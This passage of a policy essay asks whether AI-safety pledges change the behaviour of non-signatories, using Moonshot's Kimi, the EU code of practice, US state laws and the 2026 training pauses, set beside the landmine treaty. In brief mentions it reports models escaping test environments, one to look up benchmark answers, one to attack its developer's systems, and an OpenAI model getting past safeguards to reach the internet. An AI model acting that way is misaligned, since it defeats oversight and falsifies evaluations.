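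Unlike a filter, removing skills from a model still has an effect after someone downloads the weights, although a user with enough data and computing power could train those skills back in.

Moonshot said it curbed the new Kimi model's hacking ability because its open models should not be better at hacking than every existing model (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*). The company also said that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It argued that open models help defenders find flaws in their own software, so it did not want to remove the skill entirely.

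Several other pressures may have contributed. British and American government testers had examined Kimi K3 earlier in the year. On average it completed 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models reached 28.5, according to the US standards agency NIST. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The British testing institute warned of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" from open models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that K3 drew more criticism in August after it broke out of a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online.

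Moonshot also had political reasons to be careful. The White House had accused it in July of using banned Nvidia chips, and an American official alleged that it had trained K3 on the output of an Anthropic model. A company already in trouble with Washington would not want hackers to use its next model in a major attack, although cutting the model's hacking skills would not answer either charge.

The Chinese government's most specific action probably came too late to have prompted the removal. About a week before the release, it proposed banning exports of AI tools that generate malware and limiting exports of tools that find software flaws. Moonshot had removed material from two stages of training and then tested the result, which presumably took much longer than a week. But Moonshot may have known the rules were coming, and they gave it a good reason to publicise what it had done.

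None of the reasons that Maier, Baptista and Constantin report refers to the Seoul commitments. Soon afterwards MiniMax, a signatory, took a similar step. It restricted some capabilities in the public version of its M4 model and said it would offer them separately to a limited number of Chinese research institutions, according to Ma. M4 had shown that it could break out of test environments and attack the company's own systems. A signatory and a non-signatory thus reacted in much the same way within about two months. They more likely did so because their models had become dangerous enough to worry them than because of spillover from the pledge. MiniMax had signed well before and is not known to have restricted earlier models in this way.

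### Measured against the Seoul commitments

Moonshot met part of the Seoul standard. The company tested for a severe risk before publishing the weights, acted to reduce it, and published the results, including the unflattering figure of 81%. Many signatories have probably never published such a direct measurement of how well a safeguard worked.

Moonshot is not known to have published a framework, and its announcement covers only hacking, not biological weapons or loss of control. No one outside the company had confirmed its test results when it announced them. Moonshot has not explained what it would do with a model that remained too dangerous after the removal.

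The biggest difference is how the threshold is set. Under the Seoul commitments, companies decide what level of risk would be intolerable, while Moonshot considers only whether closed models can already do more. Its limit therefore rises whenever American companies release a model that is better at hacking. If signatories held their strongest models back, Moonshot would have to hold back too to follow its own principle, and DeepSeek's models would reach its strictest tier sooner. Signatories' restraint could therefore affect companies that never signed, but the effect would depend on what the signatories released, not on what they had promised.

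Whether K3.1 Pro counts as a frontier model under the Seoul commitments is debatable. Moonshot's principle is to stay behind the leaders in hacking, and the commitments do not cover models that are behind. On one coding test, however, Moonshot reported a score of 65.7%, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2% and just short of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. A signatory could hardly argue that the commitments did not cover such a model.

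In December 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested K3.1 Pro's remaining hacking ability on three simulated networks with stronger defences than those it had used before. The model performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it was the first open-weight model to reach that level, though neither model completed the hardest network. The result is consistent with Moonshot's claim to be behind the frontier, since Mythos 5 was about five months old when K3.1 Pro's weights came out. But Anthropic can still add safeguards to Mythos 5 or withdraw it, while Moonshot cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Under the Seoul commitments, Moonshot would have had to decide in advance whether that level of hacking ability was acceptable in a model that anyone can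 download.

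## The European AI code of practice: refusing to sign when a law applies anyway

In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks. Meta is the clearest example of an AI company declining to sign a pledge, because it was offered a specific code, rejected it publicly and gave reasons. But Meta must still obey the AI Act, the EU law that the code helps companies comply with, so any good conduct by Meta might be due entirely to the law.

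### How the code relates to the AI Act

Under the Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. Independent experts wrote the code, published on 10 July 2025, to explain how companies can meet these requirements. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

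The law's duties apply to companies whether or not they sign the code. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign can show compliance by following the code, with less paperwork and more legal certainty. Companies that don't sign must show compliance "through other means", according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter.

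Companies were also under some pressure to sign. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to join. Companies that signed the Seoul commitments got no such advantage.

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Providers of models that were on the European market before the duties took effect have until August 2027 to publish a training-data summary. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI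 models, block market access*, 2026). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026).

### What Meta did after refusing

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced on 18 July 2025 that the company would not sign the code. He said it created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and contained measures that went far beyond the scope of the Act (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He also said it could slow down AI in Europe (The Decoder, *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*). The Commission says signing makes a company's legal position more certain. Both could be right, because signing settles how a company will comply but may commit it to details that the Act does not strictly require.

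Meta continued to publish safety frameworks. It published its first in February 2025, at the Seoul deadline, and in April 2026 it announced a "significantly updated and more rigorous version" in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control. In it, Meta promises to publish a risk report for each frontier release, such as the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026). Muse Spark 1.1 reached Meta's "high risk" threshold before safeguards were applied. Meta released it after concluding that the safeguards had reduced the remaining risk to "moderate or lower" in every area.

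Meta refused to sign the code but is doing much of what the code's safety chapter sets out. California law looks like a more direct influence than the code. Meta promises to give authorities summaries of the risks from using its models internally, "as appropriate", and California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state such summaries. Meta also promises to protect employees who report a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" arising from catastrophic risk, which is nearly the wording of SB 53's whistleblower section.

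The code's safety chapter lists a fourth risk area, harmful manipulation, that is not among Meta's three. Google, which signed the full code, has added it to its framework. This difference is consistent with the code changing what signatories did while Meta followed only the law. But it is only one difference, and DeepSeek, which also did not sign, covers manipulation too.

### xAI's partial signature

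xAI was among the first companies to sign the safety chapter, in summer 2025. Its later frameworks show how much that signature changed:

| xAI's framework | Nearest legal date | Main risk areas |
|---|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | AI Act duties began on 2 August 2025 | Malicious use, loss of control |
| 31 December 2025 | SB 53 took effect the next day | The same two |
| 30 June 2026 | EU enforcement began on 2 August 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation |

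xAI's August version was the overdue revision of its Seoul draft. The December version, xAI (2025), declares compliance with SB 53. The June version, xAI (2026), cites the code's safety chapter as the source of its four areas. Harmful manipulation is the clearest addition, because the earlier versions already had a broad category for "malicious use". xAI adopted the code's list about eleven months after signing and five weeks before the Commission could impose fines. The approach of enforcement explains that timing better than the signature does.

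xAI has also done part of what it did not sign up to. In July 2026 it published its first training-data summary under the Act, for Grok 4.5. In it, xAI states that it has not signed the code and honours website owners' opt-outs directly, according to Maynard, in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*. That is accurate for the copyright chapter, though not for the safety chapter.

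A company's written framework reveals little about the quality of its safety work. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Meta, which had signed no part of the code, rose from sixth to fourth place. xAI fell from fourth to seventh, and Mistral, a full signatory, came last. These rankings show no link between signing the code and better safety, though they also depend on how competitors perform and on reviewers' partly subjective judgments.

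Comparisons of transparency point to a selection effect. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave signatories, including xAI, an average score 11.2 points higher than non-signatories. It nevertheless described the impact of EU policy so far as minimal, because the code came out midway through the study and penalties were not yet in force. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, found a much smaller gap across 39 models, with 27.6 for signatories and 26.3 for non-signatories. Nearly all of that gap came from documents such as acceptable-use policies, which companies selling access to their models need anyway. Signatories were no more open about training data or computing costs.

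### The first months of enforcement

On 24 August 2026 the Commission sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent theft of their models, what access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, would not name the recipients, and that Meta did not immediately answer when asked whether it was one.

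Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, thinks the requests show that the Commission expects companies to have signed the code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". If so, the Commission is using the code to assess even the companies that refused to sign it. Meta may have gained some freedom to choose its methods by refusing, but it would still have to satisfy the Commission on the subjects the code covers.

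The Commission has also scrutinized companies that signed. In September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a spokesman said the Commission could in extreme cases "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission had sent further questions about safety incidents to OpenAI and Anthropic, both full signatories. No fine or recall is known to have followed.

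The best evidence that enforcement affected non-signatories comes from training-data summaries. By 7 August 2026, researchers at the AI Accountability Lab had found 39 summaries, and MiniMax was the only Chinese provider that had published any (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026)). The lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now has 80, including summaries from DeepSeek, ByteDance and Tencent, none of which has signed the code. The Commission had questioned companies that had not published a summary, so the timing suggests that its enforcement worked. But the researchers had found summaries very hard to locate and may have missed some in August.

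The same list includes 46 models that appear to lack a required summary, all from signatories. The researchers probably looked mainly at signatories when searching for missing summaries, since Alibaba and Moonshot are absent from both lists even though the researchers had remarked on the lack of Chinese summaries in August. The count therefore doesn't show that signatories do worse than non-signatories.

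The summaries that have been published often give little detail. Those for Meta's Muse Spark and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 both received a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, although Meta declined to sign the code and Anthropic signed it in full.

### Safety frameworks become law in three American states

American states have written the main promise of the voluntary commitments, to publish a safety framework, directly into law, with no equivalent of the EU's code for companies to sign.

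Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, report on new models before release, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state and report critical safety incidents (Mayer Brown, 2025), and it protects whistleblowers. Catastrophic risks include those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill. The law creates no new liability for harm caused by AI systems (Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*, 2025), but a large developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty. California can therefore now partly enforce a promise that was unenforceable when companies made it in Seoul, including against companies that never made it.

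New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Illinois will also become the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). None of the voluntary commitments had required such audits.

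No developer is known to have published its first safety framework only because one of these laws required it. Meta and xAI had published theirs before SB 53 existed. For companies like these, the law mostly makes it harder to withdraw or ignore a framework. A better test would be a large American developer that had signed and published nothing before 2026, but most of the large ones had signed in Seoul.

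### Would the laws have come anyway?

Supporters of voluntary pledges can argue that the pledges work by becoming law. Companies try out a practice, legislators see that it is feasible, and a statute then imposes it on everyone. The opening findings of SB 53 are direct evidence for this. In them, the legislature noted that major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public, so reporting had to become mandatory. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #59* similarly describes the European code as formalising existing practices such as safety frameworks.

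The dates weaken the argument. EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, five months before the Seoul summit, and California's first attempt at legislation, SB 1047, dates from February 2024. The Seoul pledge therefore cannot have prompted either one, though the White House commitments and Anthropic's first framework came earlier and could have influenced both. The rapid progress of AI after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 would probably have led to legislation without any pledges.

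The pledges more plausibly shaped what the laws contain. California could have started with licences, liability or compulsory testing by the state. Instead, it required companies to write down and follow their own rules, which is close to what they had promised. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before Newsom signed California's SB 53, but Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law. By then, New York could use that statute as a model and did not need a pledge.

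This influence can also make laws weaker. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that SB 1047 was stricter than SB 53. SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. SB 53 made the Seoul signatories' promise to publish frameworks a legal requirement, but it has no general ban on releasing a model whose risks are intolerable. Legislators may have stopped at what developers were already doing because it was convenient.

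There is less evidence that companies used pledges to delay legislation. Newsom objected to SB 1047 mainly because it singled out models by size and cost instead of by how people used them. Mistral had signed in Seoul and was ready to sign the European code when it joined other companies in asking for a two-year delay to the AI Act. The Commission refused. Industry groups including TechNet opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it. Voluntary promises did not stop companies from resisting binding rules, but these cases do not show that the promises made the resistance more effective. The use of voluntary norms against a treaty on autonomous weapons is a stronger example of pledges being used to resist binding rules.

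The pledges probably gave legislators a ready-made requirement and made it easier to impose, since the largest companies already met much of it. They were not why legislators acted in the first place.

### Where the law stops

Legal duties can change the conduct of a company that would never sign a pledge, but only where the law applies. The AI Act covers companies outside the EU if they serve the European market, as 高 (2026) notes in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. That gives DeepSeek and ByteDance a reason to comply. Maynard found no training-data summary for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, but notes that Moonshot would owe one only if it had placed the model on the EU market. A developer can avoid the duty by staying out of that market, and people elsewhere can still use its model.

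Courts can narrow a law's reach further. xAI published a training-data summary for Europe but is fighting a California law that requires similar disclosure. In November 2026, it asked a federal appeals court to reverse a judge who had refused to block the law's enforcement against the company, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

Armed forces are harder to bind by law. The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and neither the EU nor California can legislate for the Chinese or Russian army.

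## What moved outsiders and what did not: the cases compared

Outsiders changed their conduct in most of these cases, but there is seldom good evidence that a pledge or treaty was the reason.

| Case | What changed among outsiders | Likeliest route | Evidence that the commitment caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine treaty, 1997 | The United States almost stopped using antipersonnel mines but kept stocks; Russia later used them on a huge scale | Stigma, alongside low military need | Weak for American use, good for the wording of some American policies |
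| Armed groups' landmine pledges, from 2000 | Sudan's government ratified the treaty after the rebels' pledge | Reassurance | Moderate for Sudan, weak elsewhere |
| Cluster munitions convention, 2008 | Elbit gave up its cluster shell, and state-owned Tomer took over the design | Investors | Good for Elbit, weak for Textron |
| Autonomous weapons pledge, 2018 | No known change | None | None |
| Declaration on military AI, 2023 | China affirmed human control of nuclear decisions | A bargain between two leaders | Weak |
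| Seoul safety commitments, 2024 | DeepSeek published a safety framework; Moonshot reduced a model's hacking ability | Imitation, and worry about their own models | Weak |
| European code of practice, 2025 | Meta strengthened its framework; three Chinese companies published training-data summaries | Law | Good for the law, weak for the code |

The best evidence that outsiders changed their behavior comes from the cases of Elbit and the training-data summaries. In both, a shareholder or regulator used its power over a particular outsider. There is much less evidence that general disapproval had an effect.

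### Stigma

Stigma mostly affected what outsiders said. Myanmar denied that its bombs were cluster munitions, and American officials said their mines were the safe kind. Stigma could change conduct only if other people could see the act and tell who was responsible, the outsider cared what they thought, and the weapon was worth little to the outsider at the time. When the war in Ukraine made mines and cluster munitions valuable again, the Biden administration sent Ukraine both.

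Bower argues that the landmine treaty influences non-members partly because it belongs to a wider system of rules. If that is right, a pledge without such a system behind it should attach less stigma to the conduct it condemns. The 2018 pledge is consistent with this. The companies it was meant to shame sell to armies that have not renounced autonomous weapons, so hardly anyone in their market would think worse of them for making such weapons.

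### Suppliers, investors and allies

Investors changed Elbit's behavior but could not influence Tomer, and the Pentagon found other suppliers after Anthropic refused. In both cases, the buyer needed only one willing supplier. Pressure through suppliers should therefore work best when all of them take part or when replacing one takes years.

American allies controlled things the United States wanted, such as bases and transit routes, but they used this influence sparingly, even when American shells for Ukraine reportedly passed through Germany. Many of these allies also wanted Ukraine to be better armed, so their restraint may be poor evidence of how much influence they had.

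### Law

Laws had the clearest effect on companies that had not signed pledges, but only where those companies wanted to sell and an authority could fine them. Pledges helped shape some of these laws, so the pledges may have influenced outsiders more through legislation than directly.

The prospect of a law may also affect who signs. In September 2026 six companies joined President Trump in a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists them as Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, and reports that the White House was considering making the framework binding. Meta had refused the European code a year earlier. The two texts differ, so the comparison is imperfect, but a company probably finds it harder to refuse its own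 government, especially one that may legislate.

### Imitation

DeepSeek and Moonshot took on real burdens although nobody is known to have penalised them for staying out of the Seoul commitments. Outsiders can imitate signatories in this way only if they have the same problem and can see how the signatories dealt with it. Such imitation does not require a pledge, and a published framework is probably more useful to copy than a signature.

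Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks a company can show that a responsible practice is possible, and market pressure will then push its competitors to match it. He calls this strategy a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). For example, when a recruit accepts a job at Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few recruits have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

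This is Amodei's account of his own company's influence, and he doesn't name the companies or practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may cite a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead the other companies about how much it matters. His more serious objection is that Anthropic has to compete on capability to set an example on safety, since Amodei says the strategy works better for the leading company, and that this draws its rivals into a faster race. Job candidates also put pressure only on companies that compete for the same people, so a Chinese developer is less exposed to it than Google is, and an army is hardly exposed at all.

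### Why a cascade stops, and how it can reverse

Norms often spread quickly and then stall. A small threshold model with invented numbers shows how this can happen without anyone changing their mind about the norm.

Ten actors value a weapon at 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 9.5, 12 and 15. Using it carries a stigma that grows as more of them give it up:

cost of use = 10 × share of actors that have given it up

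An actor gives up the weapon when the penalty for keeping it is at least as large as the weapon's value to that actor. The two actors that value it at zero give it up immediately, which raises the penalty to 2 for everyone else.

| Actors that have given it up | Cost of use | Who gives it up next |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | Those that value it at 1 and 2 |
| 4 | 4 | Those that value it at 3 and 4 |
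| 6 | 6 | The one that values it at 5 |
| 7 | 7 | Nobody |

The cascade stops at seven because the next actor values the weapon at 9.5. Persuading it would take other pressure worth at least 2.5, perhaps from a supplier or a regulator. Even if all nine other actors gave up the weapon, the stigma would be only 9. Stigma alone therefore can't persuade any of the last three actors, which want the weapon most.

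The result also depends on small differences in how much actors value the weapon. If the actors that value it at 1 and 2 had both valued it at 2.5, the cascade would have stopped at two. An observer could hardly have told the two groups apart beforehand, which may be part of why scholars cannot predict when a norm will tip.

Now suppose that a war breaks out and adds 3 to the values of 3, 4 and 5, making them 6, 7 and 8.

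| Actors still abstaining | Cost of use | Who resumes use |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | The one that now values it at 8 |
| 6 | 6 | The one that now values it at 7 |
| 5 | 5 | The one that now values it at 6 |
| 4 | 4 | Nobody |

The war alone would have made only one of the three resume. With the cost at 7, the actor that now values the weapon at 6 would have kept abstaining. It resumes only because the other two did so first. A reversal can therefore spread to actors that did not have enough reason to start it.

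The five European withdrawals from the landmine treaty look something like this, since they came within about two months of each other. But all five governments feared Russia, and each might have left without the others. The withdrawals also stopped at five of the treaty's 166 members, most of which do not border Russia. The model overstates how easily one departure leads to another because it assumes that every actor pays equal attention to all the others.

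If the war ends and the three values fall back, the model returns to seven abstainers without any new campaign. Real governments would probably take longer, because they would have to rejoin a treaty and give up weapons they had just bought.

The landmine treaty also limits withdrawal, which slows a reversal. Voluntary promises usually have no such limits, so Google could drop its promise not to pursue AI for weapons with a blog post.

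### When restraint helps a rival

In the threshold model, one actor's restraint always makes the weapon less attractive to the others. But restraint can also make it more attractive to a rival, because a country that has given up mines is easier to attack with them. Armed groups were more likely to use mines when the government they were fighting had joined the landmine treaty, though its joining may not have been the cause.

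The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, had this problem in mind when he spoke of a "prisoner's dilemma" at the A Coruña summit, as Waldersee reported. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In the invented example below, two rival countries choose whether to hold back a military AI system or build it. The numbers are the first country's payoffs, and the second country faces the same choice.

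| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Country builds | 5 | 1 |

If its rival holds back, a country gets 5 by building and 3 by holding back. If its rival builds, the country gets 1 by building and 0 by holding back. Both countries therefore build and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. A promise by one country doesn't change these payoffs, so it gives the other no reason to hold back. Both would hold back only if stigma lowered the value of building by more than 2 points.

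If building while the rival holds back is worth 2 instead of 5, and the other payoffs stay the same, each country prefers to hold back when it expects the other to do so, and to build when it doesn't. A promise can then be enough to make the rival hold back, if the rival believes it. Sudan's government seems to have been in this position, since it apparently felt able to ratify the landmine treaty after the rebels' pledge. Russia does not seem to have been in this position when it invaded Ukraine, which had renounced mines.

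It is hard to know which version describes military AI, though Brekelmans assumed the harsher one. Chinese papers on military AI warn against seeking absolute advantage, but a government in either position might write that.

Monitoring can help even in the harsher version if the rivals face the choice repeatedly. Suppose both begin by holding back, and each will build permanently once it catches the other building. A country that cheats gains 2 points in every round until its rival notices (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 points in every round after that (1 instead of 3). It comes out ahead only if the cheating stays hidden for more than half the time the two countries expect to be rivals. A training run might stay hidden that long, though a minefield probably would not.

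### The pauses and proposals of November 2026

AI companies face a similar choice. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development* (2026), Anthropic suggested a worldwide slowdown in the most advanced AI development in June 2026 but warned that if only one company stopped, its rivals would race ahead. The next month, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

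On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had slowed down alone, to a limited extent. It had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights better and improve its alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Amodei said no security incident prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make later models more capable.

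Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" for a pretraining pause because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He added that they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (reproduced in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the pause to delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, points out that Anthropic did not stop its other research and thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates this delay.

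Both could be right. A six-week delay might use up half of a three-month lead for Anthropic while hardly affecting when dangerous AI arrives. If so, the delay is a poor argument for restraint, since a competitor that copied it would also give up a lot for very little safety. The 14-day wait looks like a better example. Lifland's group expects that if Anthropic kept to it as progress sped up, the wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four.

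OpenAI asked for something closer to a pledge. On the same day, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, argued in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability) becomes relative to people. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI says the rules must be shared so that cautious companies are not left behind. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post does not say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

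The two companies also disagree on what to measure. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed perplexity, a score of how badly a model predicts text, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Lower scores mean better predictions, so a limit would set a minimum score for every company's models.

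Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan accepts that the score is an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. It misses much of what makes a model capable, because companies measure it before reinforcement learning improves skills such as coding. It is also easy to game, and it would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning. The companies also disagree about the threshold for slowing down, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI and Anthropic unveil AI speedometers but no brakes* (2026).

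### What the other developers did

According to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026), OpenAI stopped training its most powerful models in September because an internal model had got around its safeguards and gained internet access. This was two months before Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, so OpenAI's pause does not count as spillover from it.

There is better evidence that disclosure spread. Pachocki published OpenAI's perplexity figures although he admitted that they give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Within two weeks, Kaplan published the equivalent figures for Anthropic and wrote that he was "responding in kind". Few outsiders in the other cases gave such a direct reason for following someone else's example. But publishing a chart is a much smaller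 sacrifice than delaying a model, and Anthropic was already campaigning for shared limits.

It is too early to know whether Google, Meta, xAI or the Chinese developers will slow down. It may also be hard to find out, since a company can postpone or start a training run without telling anyone.

China is the hardest case. On 6 December Amodei said that the United States should pause only as part of a global move that included China. He called the chances of China joining "very low" but said "we should try", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026) reports that he wants such a pause to be verifiable. According to his essay, the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But in early October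 President Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

Lifland instead thinks the best course is to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the offer is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, development would resume, but only as fast as needed to keep the lead. In his essay, Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

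A unilateral US pause could work, as going first apparently did in Sudan, if China would hold back once it trusted the United States to do the same. If China would rather win than have both countries hold back, the pause would only give it time to catch up. Lithuania also went first, renouncing cluster munitions before its neighbours, and later complained that none had followed.

### How AI differs from mines

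The landmine treaty had several advantages that AI norms lack. One is that mines leave craters, fragments and injured people, so investigators can often establish that somebody laid them, even if they cannot tell who. Much of what AI pledges cover happens inside data centres and classified networks. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their research AI performs, how well they oversee their AI agents and how they divide up their computing power. These figures would help, but without independent checks, others would have to trust the companies to report them accurately.

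Independent checking of AI companies has started, but on terms that campaigners against landmines would not have accepted. *Landmine Monitor* does not need an army's permission to publish. The evaluation group METR got extensive access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could share its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers, which is a reasonable concern and would arise at any company worth monitoring.

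The forbidden act is also less clear for AI than for landmines. The landmine treaty's negotiators could define an antipersonnel mine by what sets it off. Governments did not agree on a text defining autonomous weapons until 2026, and two companies that both want a limit on AI cannot agree on what unit to measure it in. When a norm is vague, an outsider that rejects it can plausibly say that it already complies.

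Above all, AI is worth more than mines were. A former head of the Marine Corps doubted that mines had been much use in recent wars, and no large company's future depended on selling them. Frontier AI is central to its developers' business, and the American and Chinese armed forces both want more of it. In the threshold model, the values on the right of the list would keep rising while the stigma stayed the same.

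There is still a reasonable case that some AI norms will spread. Under most of them, developers would keep building AI but test it, publish the results and fix the problems they find. That is closer to the rule that mines must self-destruct, which both Trump administrations kept, than to a total ban on mines. Developers also have a selfish reason to follow such norms, because a model that escapes its test environment endangers the company that built it, whereas a minefield mostly endangers people other than the army that laid it.

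The small number of frontier AI developers could make a pledge more effective or less. Mines are cheap enough for rebels to make at home, while only a handful of companies can train a frontier model, so a norm has to cover far fewer actors. These companies also hire from the same pool of researchers, at least within one country, and many of those researchers have publicly asked for a slower pace. But one company declining out of five leaves a much bigger gap than one state out of 197. If that company publishes its weights, anyone can use a model that the other four would have held back.

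One advantage of open weights for monitoring is that anyone can test them. Britain's AI Security Institute could measure the hacking ability of Moonshot's model after its release whether or not Moonshot had signed anything. Norms about what companies publish may therefore come to work somewhat like the norm against mines, with outsiders open to criticism based on evidence they don't control. Norms about what a company trains and uses internally lack this check, because a rival would have to take the word of the company or of an evaluator it had let in.
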